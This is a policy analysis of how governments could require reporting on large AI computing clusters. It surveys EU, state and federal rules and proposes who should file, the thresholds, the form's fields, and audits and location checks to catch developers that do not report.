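Operators of European data centers report under a different law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which aims to cut the centers' use of electricity and water. It covers any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts per H100, 500 kilowatts is enough for only about 340 chips, so practically every AI cluster in the EU should be in a data center whose operator has to report.

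Each year the data center's owner or operator reports the center's name, municipality, owner, operator, floor area and energy use, among other things. An inspector could use this to find buildings and a person to call at each one. The reports go into a European database, but the public sees mostly combined figures. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

In these reports, "owner" means the owner of the building. If Lake Mariner were in Finland, TeraWulf's project company and Fluidstack would probably be listed as owner and operator, but Anthropic and the company that owns its racks would not have to be listed. A tenant that arrived in June and left in November might affect an annual report only by raising the electricity use it records.

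The Commission therefore receives a model's name from its provider and a data centre's name from its operator, but neither report has to link the two. Officials who wanted to know where a notified model had been trained would have to ask the provider.

### Bills in Congress

At least three bills in the current US Congress would give federal agencies some information about clusters, but none would create a register of them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The department could ask for a model's code, weights and training details, which might include where the training took place. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day, a thousand times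 New York's.

That bill also starts with developers, unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for regular reports on large clusters. Under the Remote Access Security Act, officials would learn about some foreign customers through license applications, and under the AI Bubble Transparency Act they would learn which lenders had money in AI. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

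The federal government could also weaken the state registrations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. If a court struck down New York's and Illinois's disclosure rules, no federal filing would replace the lists of owners those rules require.

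### The case for regulating developers directly

Legislators had good reasons to start with developers. The developer decides what to train, which safety tests to run and whether to release the model. A rule tied to the developer also still works when the chips change hands, whereas regulators would have to track leases, sales and takeovers to enforce a rule tied to the chips.

Frontier AI developers are also easy to identify, because five well-known companies dominate the field and advertise their models. If one of them failed to register, New York's attorney general could establish most of the case from its website and accounts. Tracing AI XPV's lenders would add nothing. Officials could make better use of their time by reading the companies' safety frameworks and questioning their staff.

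A hardware register might even distract regulators. Frontier development probably accounts for less than half of AI computing power, so many entries would concern recommendation systems and small models. Collecting them would burden hundreds of companies that pose little risk.

This argument is right for the known developers, and it makes the ownership of their hardware secondary. An official who wants Anthropic's risk assessments should ask Anthropic. Even for an emergency shutdown, the official would need to contact the operator rather than the owner.

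### A developer that does not come forward

Suppose a start-up, QuietCo, has raised $1 billion and earns almost nothing. It rents 50,000 H100s through a reseller at $3 an hour each and trains a model on them. The training run passes 10^26 operations in 58 days, at a cost of about $209 million, and QuietCo keeps the model for its own use.

QuietCo is a frontier developer under New York law if any of this happens in the state, but it isn't a large one, so it files no disclosure statement and sends the state no summaries of its risk assessments. It hasn't released the model to others, so it hasn't yet had to publish a report on it. It must report serious safety incidents, but New York's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. QuietCo could go unnoticed for years without breaking any registration rule.

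California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state might then need more legislation.

Now suppose that QuietCo also has a software business with $2 billion in revenue. It must register in New York but ignores the law. Officials can easily look up its revenue, but thousands of companies earn that much. They would also need evidence that QuietCo had trained a model above the threshold, and the RAISE Act gives the state's AI oversight office no express power to demand a cloud company's records. The office is also new and small. Spangler (2026) reported on its first full-time employee only in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The attorney general's AI unit dates from November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates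 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

An employee might report QuietCo. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at frontier developers of any size, but the specific protections in Illinois's AI law cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would cover nobody at a company that had no such staff. The RAISE Act itself contains no whistleblower protections.

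The EU is slightly better prepared. Its threshold is lower and has no revenue test, and the Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative if the provider hasn't reported it. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and a model that QuietCo never offers in Europe may be outside the act.

In each version of the case, somebody other than QuietCo knows enough to alert officials. The reseller knows that QuietCo rented 50,000 chips, and the operator can probably tell that the chips worked together for two months. The company that legally owns the chips may know neither fact. When the law regulates developers, officials therefore have less need for the owner's name, but they still depend on records of who used the hardware.

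New York's public list of registered developers would be more useful alongside the customer lists of the big cloud companies and resellers. An official with both could cross off every registered developer and look into the largest remaining customers. Many of them would have done nothing wrong, since a developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to register.

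## Writing a reporting rule and checking the reports

The US government once proposed a rule that would have applied to QuietCo. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it in the Federal Register (2024) that September. A company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with its machines joined by network links faster than 300 gigabits a second.

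An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster trigger was about 100,000 H100s. The bureau didn't specify a precision, and at 8-bit precision the same chip is twice as fast, which would lower the trigger to about 50,000.

QuietCo would have had to report its training run. But if the cluster contained only QuietCo's 50,000 chips, it would probably have been too small for the operator to have to report it, so officials would still have depended on QuietCo's own report.

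### What the 2024 proposal asked for

Companies would have sent the bureau a short email each quarter, then had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The proposal required the questions to cover training activities and their security, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of safety tests, and other information about safety or national security. The executive order behind the proposal also called for each cluster's location and total computing power. Neither list included the owner of the chips or the tenants, although the bureau could have added questions about them.

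To see which parties in a lease the proposal would have caught, suppose the invented cluster had 120,000 H100s instead of 20,000.

| Company | Would it have had to report? |
|---|---|
| LeaseCo, which buys the chips | Probably, though it could argue that it bought machines and CloudCo made them into a cluster |
| CloudCo, which installs and runs them | Yes |
| LabCo, which chooses the jobs | Not for the cluster, but yes for a training run above 10^26 operations |
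| The owner of the building | Probably not, since it possesses the hall and not the machines |
| ChipCo and BankCo | Not unless one of them took over the cluster |

LeaseCo and CloudCo might each have reported 120,000 chips, and the bureau would have had to work out that these were the same machines. The proposal also covered only companies organized under US law and individuals who were American or in the United States. If LeaseCo were a Cayman Islands company, it would not have had to report chips it owned in Texas.

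The bureau collected some of this information once, through a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024. The proposal never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

### Who should file

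Requiring owners to file the reports would keep the totals right, because each chip has only one owner. Lessors may also have lists of serial numbers. But LeaseCo wouldn't necessarily know if CloudCo replaced LabCo with another customer.

If only one company could file, it should be the operator, because the operator knows the address, the machines and its own customer, and can cut the power. But it may not know who is behind a reseller, and at a site like Colossus 2 it competes with its tenants.

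Only the user knows which jobs belong to which model. If the rule relied on users to report this, a developer with something to hide would be the only source of information about itself.

It would be better for the operator, owner and user each to report what they know first-hand. Sending all three the same long form would cost more and encourage them to copy one another's answers. The operator would file the main report on the cluster. The owner would file a one-page notice when it buys, leases or sells the chips. The user would report its training runs, and each reseller would name its own customers.

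The rule also has to specify who is responsible if nobody files. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not specify whether this was the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer, so each could assume that another had applied for the license. A reporting rule should make the operator responsible for the cluster report in every case. When companies divide the work, as Anthropic and Fluidstack do, "operator" should mean the company whose staff run the building.

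Companies that use their own chips need to file as well. Heim and colleagues warned against letting an AI company escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal. Google would therefore file as owner, operator and user.

### How large a cluster has to be

Export rules already contain several thresholds that could trigger reporting. They are expressed in total processing performance (TPP), which avoids the 2024 proposal's ambiguity about precision. Two come from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. For some shipments above 253 million TPP, the bureau had to receive the buyer's written promises before export, according to JD Supra. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a lighter procedure for shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one buyer.

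| Trigger in TPP | H100s | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 100,000 | 29 days | 2024 proposal, at 16-bit precision |
| 253 million | 16,000 | 6 months | AI Diffusion Rule, buyer's promises |
| 79 million | 5,000 | 19 months | Cluster size that worried Scher and Thiergart |
| 26.9 million | 1,700 | Nearly 5 years | AI Diffusion Rule, small shipments |
| 12 million | 760 | More than 10 years | November 2026 rule on remote access |

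A high trigger keeps the number of reports small. In 2024 the bureau thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its proposed thresholds. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for at most 200 clusters of 100,000, 4,000 of 5,000, or about 26,000 of 760. A low trigger, however, makes it harder to hide a large run by dividing it among small clusters.

A trigger of 5,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable compromise. Operators of clusters under 16,000 could file once a year, and operators of larger clusters could file every quarter. The Commerce Department has considered tiers before. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes an early 2026 draft that tied export licenses to planned computing capacity. The department withdrew the draft in March.

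The trigger also needs to define a single cluster. Under the 2024 proposal, a company could have connected two halls of 60,000 H100s with a 250-gigabit link and reported neither. The November rule's test for linked data centers is better because, according to Morrison Foerster, it is based on whether they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A reporting rule should use that test and also add up everything one customer rents from the same operator, because a developer can spread a run over slow links.

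### What goes on the form

| Field | Who supplies it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Street address and building | Operator | Sending an inspector or an order |
| Number, model and serial numbers of the chips | Operator and owner, separately | Counting the chips and noticing missing ones |
| Registered name of the title holder | Owner | Telling one lease from another |
| A contact who can stop jobs at any hour | Operator | Emergency shutdown |
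| Every user of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, its ultimate parent, and start and end dates | Operator, and resellers for their own customers | Export control and incident investigation |
| Anyone with the right to take over the lease or use unsold capacity | The company that leases the chips or building | Knowing who could control the cluster next |
| Training runs above 10^25 operations, with the part each provider supplied | User | Training-compute thresholds |

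The limit for naming users works at sites of every size if it is a fixed number rather than a percentage of the cluster. With a 10 percent limit, for example, a developer could rent enough chips at Colossus 2 for a frontier training run without being named on the form, because 10 percent of that cluster is about 147,000 H100-equivalents.

The form covers only guarantors who could end up running the cluster or using its chips. Broadcom would appear on Anthropic's form because it can take over the lease on the racks. Nvidia would appear on CoreWeave's because it has promised to buy unsold capacity, but AMD would not appear on OpenAI's just because of its warrants. Interest rates and shareholder lists can stay in the financing documents, and an investigator with a specific question can request them.

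### When to update a report

An accurate report can become misleading soon after a company files it. Under the 2024 schedule, a company would have filed on April 15 and again on July 15. Each report would have had to include the company's plans for the next six months, but a tenant that arrived unexpectedly on April 16 could have gone unreported for about 90 days. With 100,000 H100s, that tenant could have completed three runs of 10^26 operations in that time.

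The draft should therefore require an update within five business days, normally a calendar week, when:

- a user crosses the 1,000-chip limit in either direction
- title to the chips or the job of operating them passes to another company
- a lender or guarantor takes over after a default
- chips leave the site, or the operator links it to another one.

A tenant with 100,000 H100s would then be about a quarter of the way to 10^26 operations when the update arrived. For long contracts, the operator could easily report changes of user sooner. Anthropic and SpaceX must give each other 90 days' notice before ending their rentals, so SpaceX will usually know about a large change of user well before it happens. A sensible rule would require the operator to forward any such notice to the regulator.

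### Confidentiality and penalties

A public register would let journalists and researchers find mistakes that officials miss. It would also reveal each developer's expansion plans to competitors and give saboteurs a list of addresses. The 2024 proposal would have kept everything confidential under the Defense Production Act, which allows publication only if the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

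Publishing part of the record would be better than publishing all or none of it. The regulator could publish the operator's name, the county and a size band, such as "20,000 to 50,000 chips". Companies often announce these facts themselves, and Epoch AI's database already contains many of them. Serial numbers, tenants and takeover rights would stay confidential. Local officials could at least see whether a large building near them was missing from the published record.

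Penalties have to be large enough to matter to companies that rent chips by the thousand. Under the Defense Production Act, a willful failure to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter these companies, though the threat of prison might deter an executive. Export-control penalties are a better model because they grow with the value of the transaction. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security about $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments.

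A reporting rule could set the daily fine at the rental value of the unreported chips. For QuietCo's 50,000 H100s at $3 an hour each, the fine would be $3.6 million a day, or about $209 million over the 58-day run, doubling the cost of the training. The rule should be more lenient about honest mistakes. The 2024 proposal gave companies 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and the same period would be suitable for correcting a wrong chip count.

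### Adding up a run across providers

Suppose LabCo trains one model on 100,000 H100s for 29 days and rents half of them from each of two providers. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the figures are:

| | Chips | Operations per second | Operations in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 50,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 5.01 × 10^25 |
| Provider B | 50,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 5.01 × 10^25 |
| LabCo's model | 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 1.002 × 10^26 |

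Neither provider sees a run above 10^26. Lowering the providers' threshold to 5 × 10^25 would catch this case, but LabCo could then use three providers. A provider can't tell whether a job it hosts is the whole run or part of one, however low the threshold is.

LabCo therefore has to report the total and how much each provider supplied. Each provider has to report its own part, because otherwise nobody could check LabCo's figures. If LabCo reports only the work at Provider A, the regulator will find Provider B's record of 50,000 chips in LabCo's name with no matching run in LabCo's report. LabCo may have a good explanation, such as that it used those chips to answer customers' questions. Provider B can often tell whether that is plausible from how the chips worked together.

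The providers don't need to see each other's reports, but they must identify LabCo the same way. LabCo might rent from one through a Delaware subsidiary and from the other through an Irish one. The form should use the legal entity identifier, a 20-character company code common in financial markets, and also record the ultimate parent. To measure the computing power LabCo used, the regulator should add up only the operators' figures, since including a reseller's report would count the same chips twice.

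The providers' figures will usually add up to more than LabCo's total, because LabCo also uses its chips for failed experiments and for running finished models. A higher sum is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that LabCo hid anything. A lower sum would mean that LabCo had made a mistake or that a provider had not reported.

### How futures markets identify traders

US futures regulators had to solve a similar problem, because a trader can build up a large position through several brokers, none of which sees the whole position. Brokers therefore report large positions to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which adds up each trader's positions across brokers. In 2013 the CFTC expanded its ownership and control reports, in which brokers identify who owns or controls active trading accounts.

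Several features would carry over to compute. Brokers report an account's owner separately from its controller, the person who directs the trading. A pension fund may own an account in which a hired manager makes every decision, much as LeaseCo owns chips on which LabCo chooses every job. The reports also cover resale. When a broker holds an "omnibus" account that pools another firm's customers, the CFTC can ask that firm who they are, and can question each further firm in the chain until it reaches the trader. An official could trace the use of chips the same way, by asking Nscale, then Microsoft, then Microsoft's customer.

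The 2013 rule required firms to collect details that they had never stored in one place. CFTC staff postponed compliance several times and temporarily allowed a higher volume trigger. A compute rule would cover far fewer companies, but it should still begin with a few fields and a test filing.

The comparison with futures is weaker for checking reports. Futures trades go through a clearinghouse, which records every contract, so a broker can't easily leave one out of a report. Chips have no clearinghouse and a buyer can move them by truck, so the regulator has to check reports against records kept by others.

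### Matching the reports

For the original cluster of 20,000 chips, ChipCo might report selling 20,000, LeaseCo owning 20,000, CloudCo running 19,000, and LabCo using 16,000. The 1,000 chips missing from CloudCo's figure may be spares or awaiting repair, or somebody may have sold them. The 3,000 that CloudCo runs but LabCo doesn't report using may be idle, or another customer may be using them. An official can ask CloudCo for the serial numbers of the 1,000 and a job history for the 3,000.

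This check works because the companies have different interests. LeaseCo wants to be sure its collateral exists, and LabCo doesn't want responsibility for somebody else's computing. The check is much weaker when one company fills every role, as Google often does, or the companies are close, as SpaceX and Valor are. The regulator then needs figures from outsiders such as the chip manufacturer and the electricity supplier.

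Power readings can expose a false chip count. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts each, 20,000 H100s need about 29 megawatts. If the meter shows that the computing equipment draws 45 megawatts, the hall could contain about 11,000 more H100s. Satellite images are less precise, but they can reveal a large site whose operator never filed a report, which can't be found by comparing existing reports.

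### Chip registers and location checks

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should focus on tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centers. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many buildings. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors can start counting at the factory. A register would record each chip when it leaves the manufacturer and again whenever its owner or site changes.

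Officials could confirm some entries remotely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server at a known location. The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must be less than 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly can't be in China.

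IAPS considers this feasible and fairly cheap with software alone. The weak point is the key. Scher and Thiergart point out that if someone extracts it, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip that is now in Shenzhen.

Congress is considering a location requirement in the Chip Security Act. Negotiators may include it in the annual defense bill, whose final text should appear this month. The chip industry's trade association has called the act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's technical staff saying, "yeah, of course we can do this." His account makes the objection that the technology is impossible look weak, though Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not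 commented. Technology that works in a laboratory also may not work on millions of chips.

The bill would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering to the government, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Those reports would help fill a large gap in what the bureau knows. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

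A chip's location does not establish who controls it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check confirms only one field on the form, and officials need the operator's and resellers' reports for the others.

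### Audits

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose CloudCo has secretly sold 1,000 of its 20,000 chips. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 200 chips are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance.

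Inspections have to be unannounced, because an operator with a month's warning could borrow chips to replace missing ones. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the bill for mentioning only "periodic" audits and points to nuclear inspections as a better model. The Commerce Department could also choose another of the bill's options and require no audits. A reporting rule should require some inspections at random and others where the records disagree.

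Checking what the chips computed takes more work. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, however the developer divides it. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If its operator can account for 160 million, the remaining 56 million are too few for a run that size at normal efficiency.

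That conclusion can be wrong in two ways. A second site with the same gap would bring the unexplained total to 112 million chip-hours, so the regulator has to add up the gaps across sites. The developer might also use the chips more efficiently. At an H100's full rated speed for 16-bit work, which real training runs don't reach, 28 million chip-hours would be enough. An inspector who wants to rule out a violation should use a figure closer to 28 million.

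Scher and Thiergart describe a physical check for sites whose operators claim to use them only for inference, which means answering users' questions. The operator could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still send text to users but couldn't exchange enough data with other groups to train a large model efficiently. Anthropic planned to use its SpaceX capacity mainly for inference, so a regulator could ask for this setup at Colossus 1, though Anthropic would lose the freedom to train there.

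Most of Scher and Thiergart's more advanced methods needed years of development, and they were designing for a government that uses all its resources to cheat. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can demand documents and prosecute people who lie. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well. A few conversations with technicians may reveal an unreported tenant sooner than any analysis of chip-hours.

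### Three cases under the draft

| Case | Who would file | What officials would learn | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPV lease: Anthropic's racks | AI XPV's manager as owner, Fluidstack for each site, and Anthropic for its runs and the takeover rights in its lease | The lessor's registered name, the racks at each address, and Broadcom's and Google's rights to take over | Anthropic could misreport a run, because Fluidstack may not measure jobs |
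| Shared campus: Colossus 2 | SpaceX for the site, its chip lessors, and SpaceX, Anthropic and any other developer as users | How many chips each developer has, including SpaceX's own team, and since when | SpaceX supplies the figures for itself, so officials need meter readings and lessors' records |
| Offshore tenant: 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, rented through a Singapore reseller | ServerCo for the site and chips, and the reseller for its customer | The customer's name and ultimate parent | The reseller could lie or the chips could move, and US officials may have no power to inspect |

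The draft would help most at the shared campus, where public statements are the only evidence of how the developers divide the machines. For Anthropic's leased racks, it would mostly save time, since a determined investigator can already identify most of the parties.

### Cost

Companies would object that a lower trigger means more paperwork. The bureau estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If the draft covered 4,000 clusters and reporting on each took 40 hours a year at $150 an hour, the total would be $24 million a year, or $6,000 per cluster. Renting 5,000 H100s for a year costs about $131 million, so filing would add less than a hundredth of a percent to that cost.

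Overlapping rules are a more serious complaint. The law firm HWG warned in its *Energy Advisory* (2024) that a patchwork of state, federal and foreign requirements could hurt American data centers. Operators in Europe already report addresses and energy use, and developers will soon file with two states. A federal form should reuse those fields where possible, and states should accept a copy of it.

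The government's own costs could be a bigger obstacle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. If a tenth of 4,000 reports contained a mismatch, its staff would have 400 cases to investigate. Software can find mismatches, but people have to visit the sites, so a rule without money for inspectors would mainly burden companies that report truthfully.

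### Leaks of trade and security secrets

A complete register would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and a developer might reasonably fear that a competitor would learn its plans. The bureau acknowledged in 2024 that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

The draft limits the damage. Developers send their training reports straight to the regulator, so SpaceX never sees Anthropic's. The form includes no code, data or model weights. The regulator could keep users' names and site addresses in separate databases and record every official who joins the two. Defense agencies could report their own clusters through classified channels.

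Some risk would remain, because officials have to join those databases to investigate an incident. That risk is a reason to collect only fields with a clear use. But cloud companies, lenders and landlords already hold most of this information, so the risk is a weak argument against collecting any at all.

### Sites abroad

A US reporting rule can and should cover any company with chips in the United States, wherever the company was formed. Abroad, the government's main leverage is its control over chip exports. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made some foreign buyers promise not to pass chips outside a list of allied countries, including by renting them out over the internet. A new rule could require regular reports on operators and tenants as a condition of each export.

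License conditions would miss some large buyers. In July 2026 the bureau announced that the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies could receive advanced AI chips in the country without a license. The reporting duty should therefore apply to exports whether or not they need a license.

Host governments can inspect sites that American officials can't. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican Senator Cotton (2025) urged the United States to help Malaysia screen the owners of its many new data-center companies. Ownership screening would miss a tenant that holds no shares in the company, but Malaysian officials could also ask who rents the machines. Governments could start simpler checks without waiting for new hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) describes methods they could put in place in about a year.

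Export conditions also have little effect on clusters of Chinese-made chips. Heim and colleagues thought compute oversight would succeed only if many countries adopted it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. To monitor a developer inside China, US officials would need an agreement with the Chinese government or would have to rely on satellite images and intelligence.

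### When models need less computing power

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, smuggling and weak enforcement have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, a fixed reporting threshold will miss models that matter.

If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. A developer could then train it in 29 days on 25,000 H100s instead of 100,000. To keep up, the regulator would have to cut its reporting threshold by three-quarters. But companies are also buying more chips, so even an unchanged threshold would cover more clusters every year. In 2024 the bureau expected to update its thresholds partly to limit how many companies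 had to report. That would mean raising them, even though better algorithms were a reason to lower them.

A regulator can't satisfy both aims with one number for long. It could keep full reports for the largest clusters and require only an operator's name, an address and a list of large users from the smaller ones. Better algorithms also help the leading developers, which so far have used them to train stronger models on even larger clusters. Reports on big clusters should therefore continue to show who is at the frontier. They will become less useful for finding a small developer that reproduces last year's dangerous model, so officials will need other ways to do that, such as testing models and investigating incidents.
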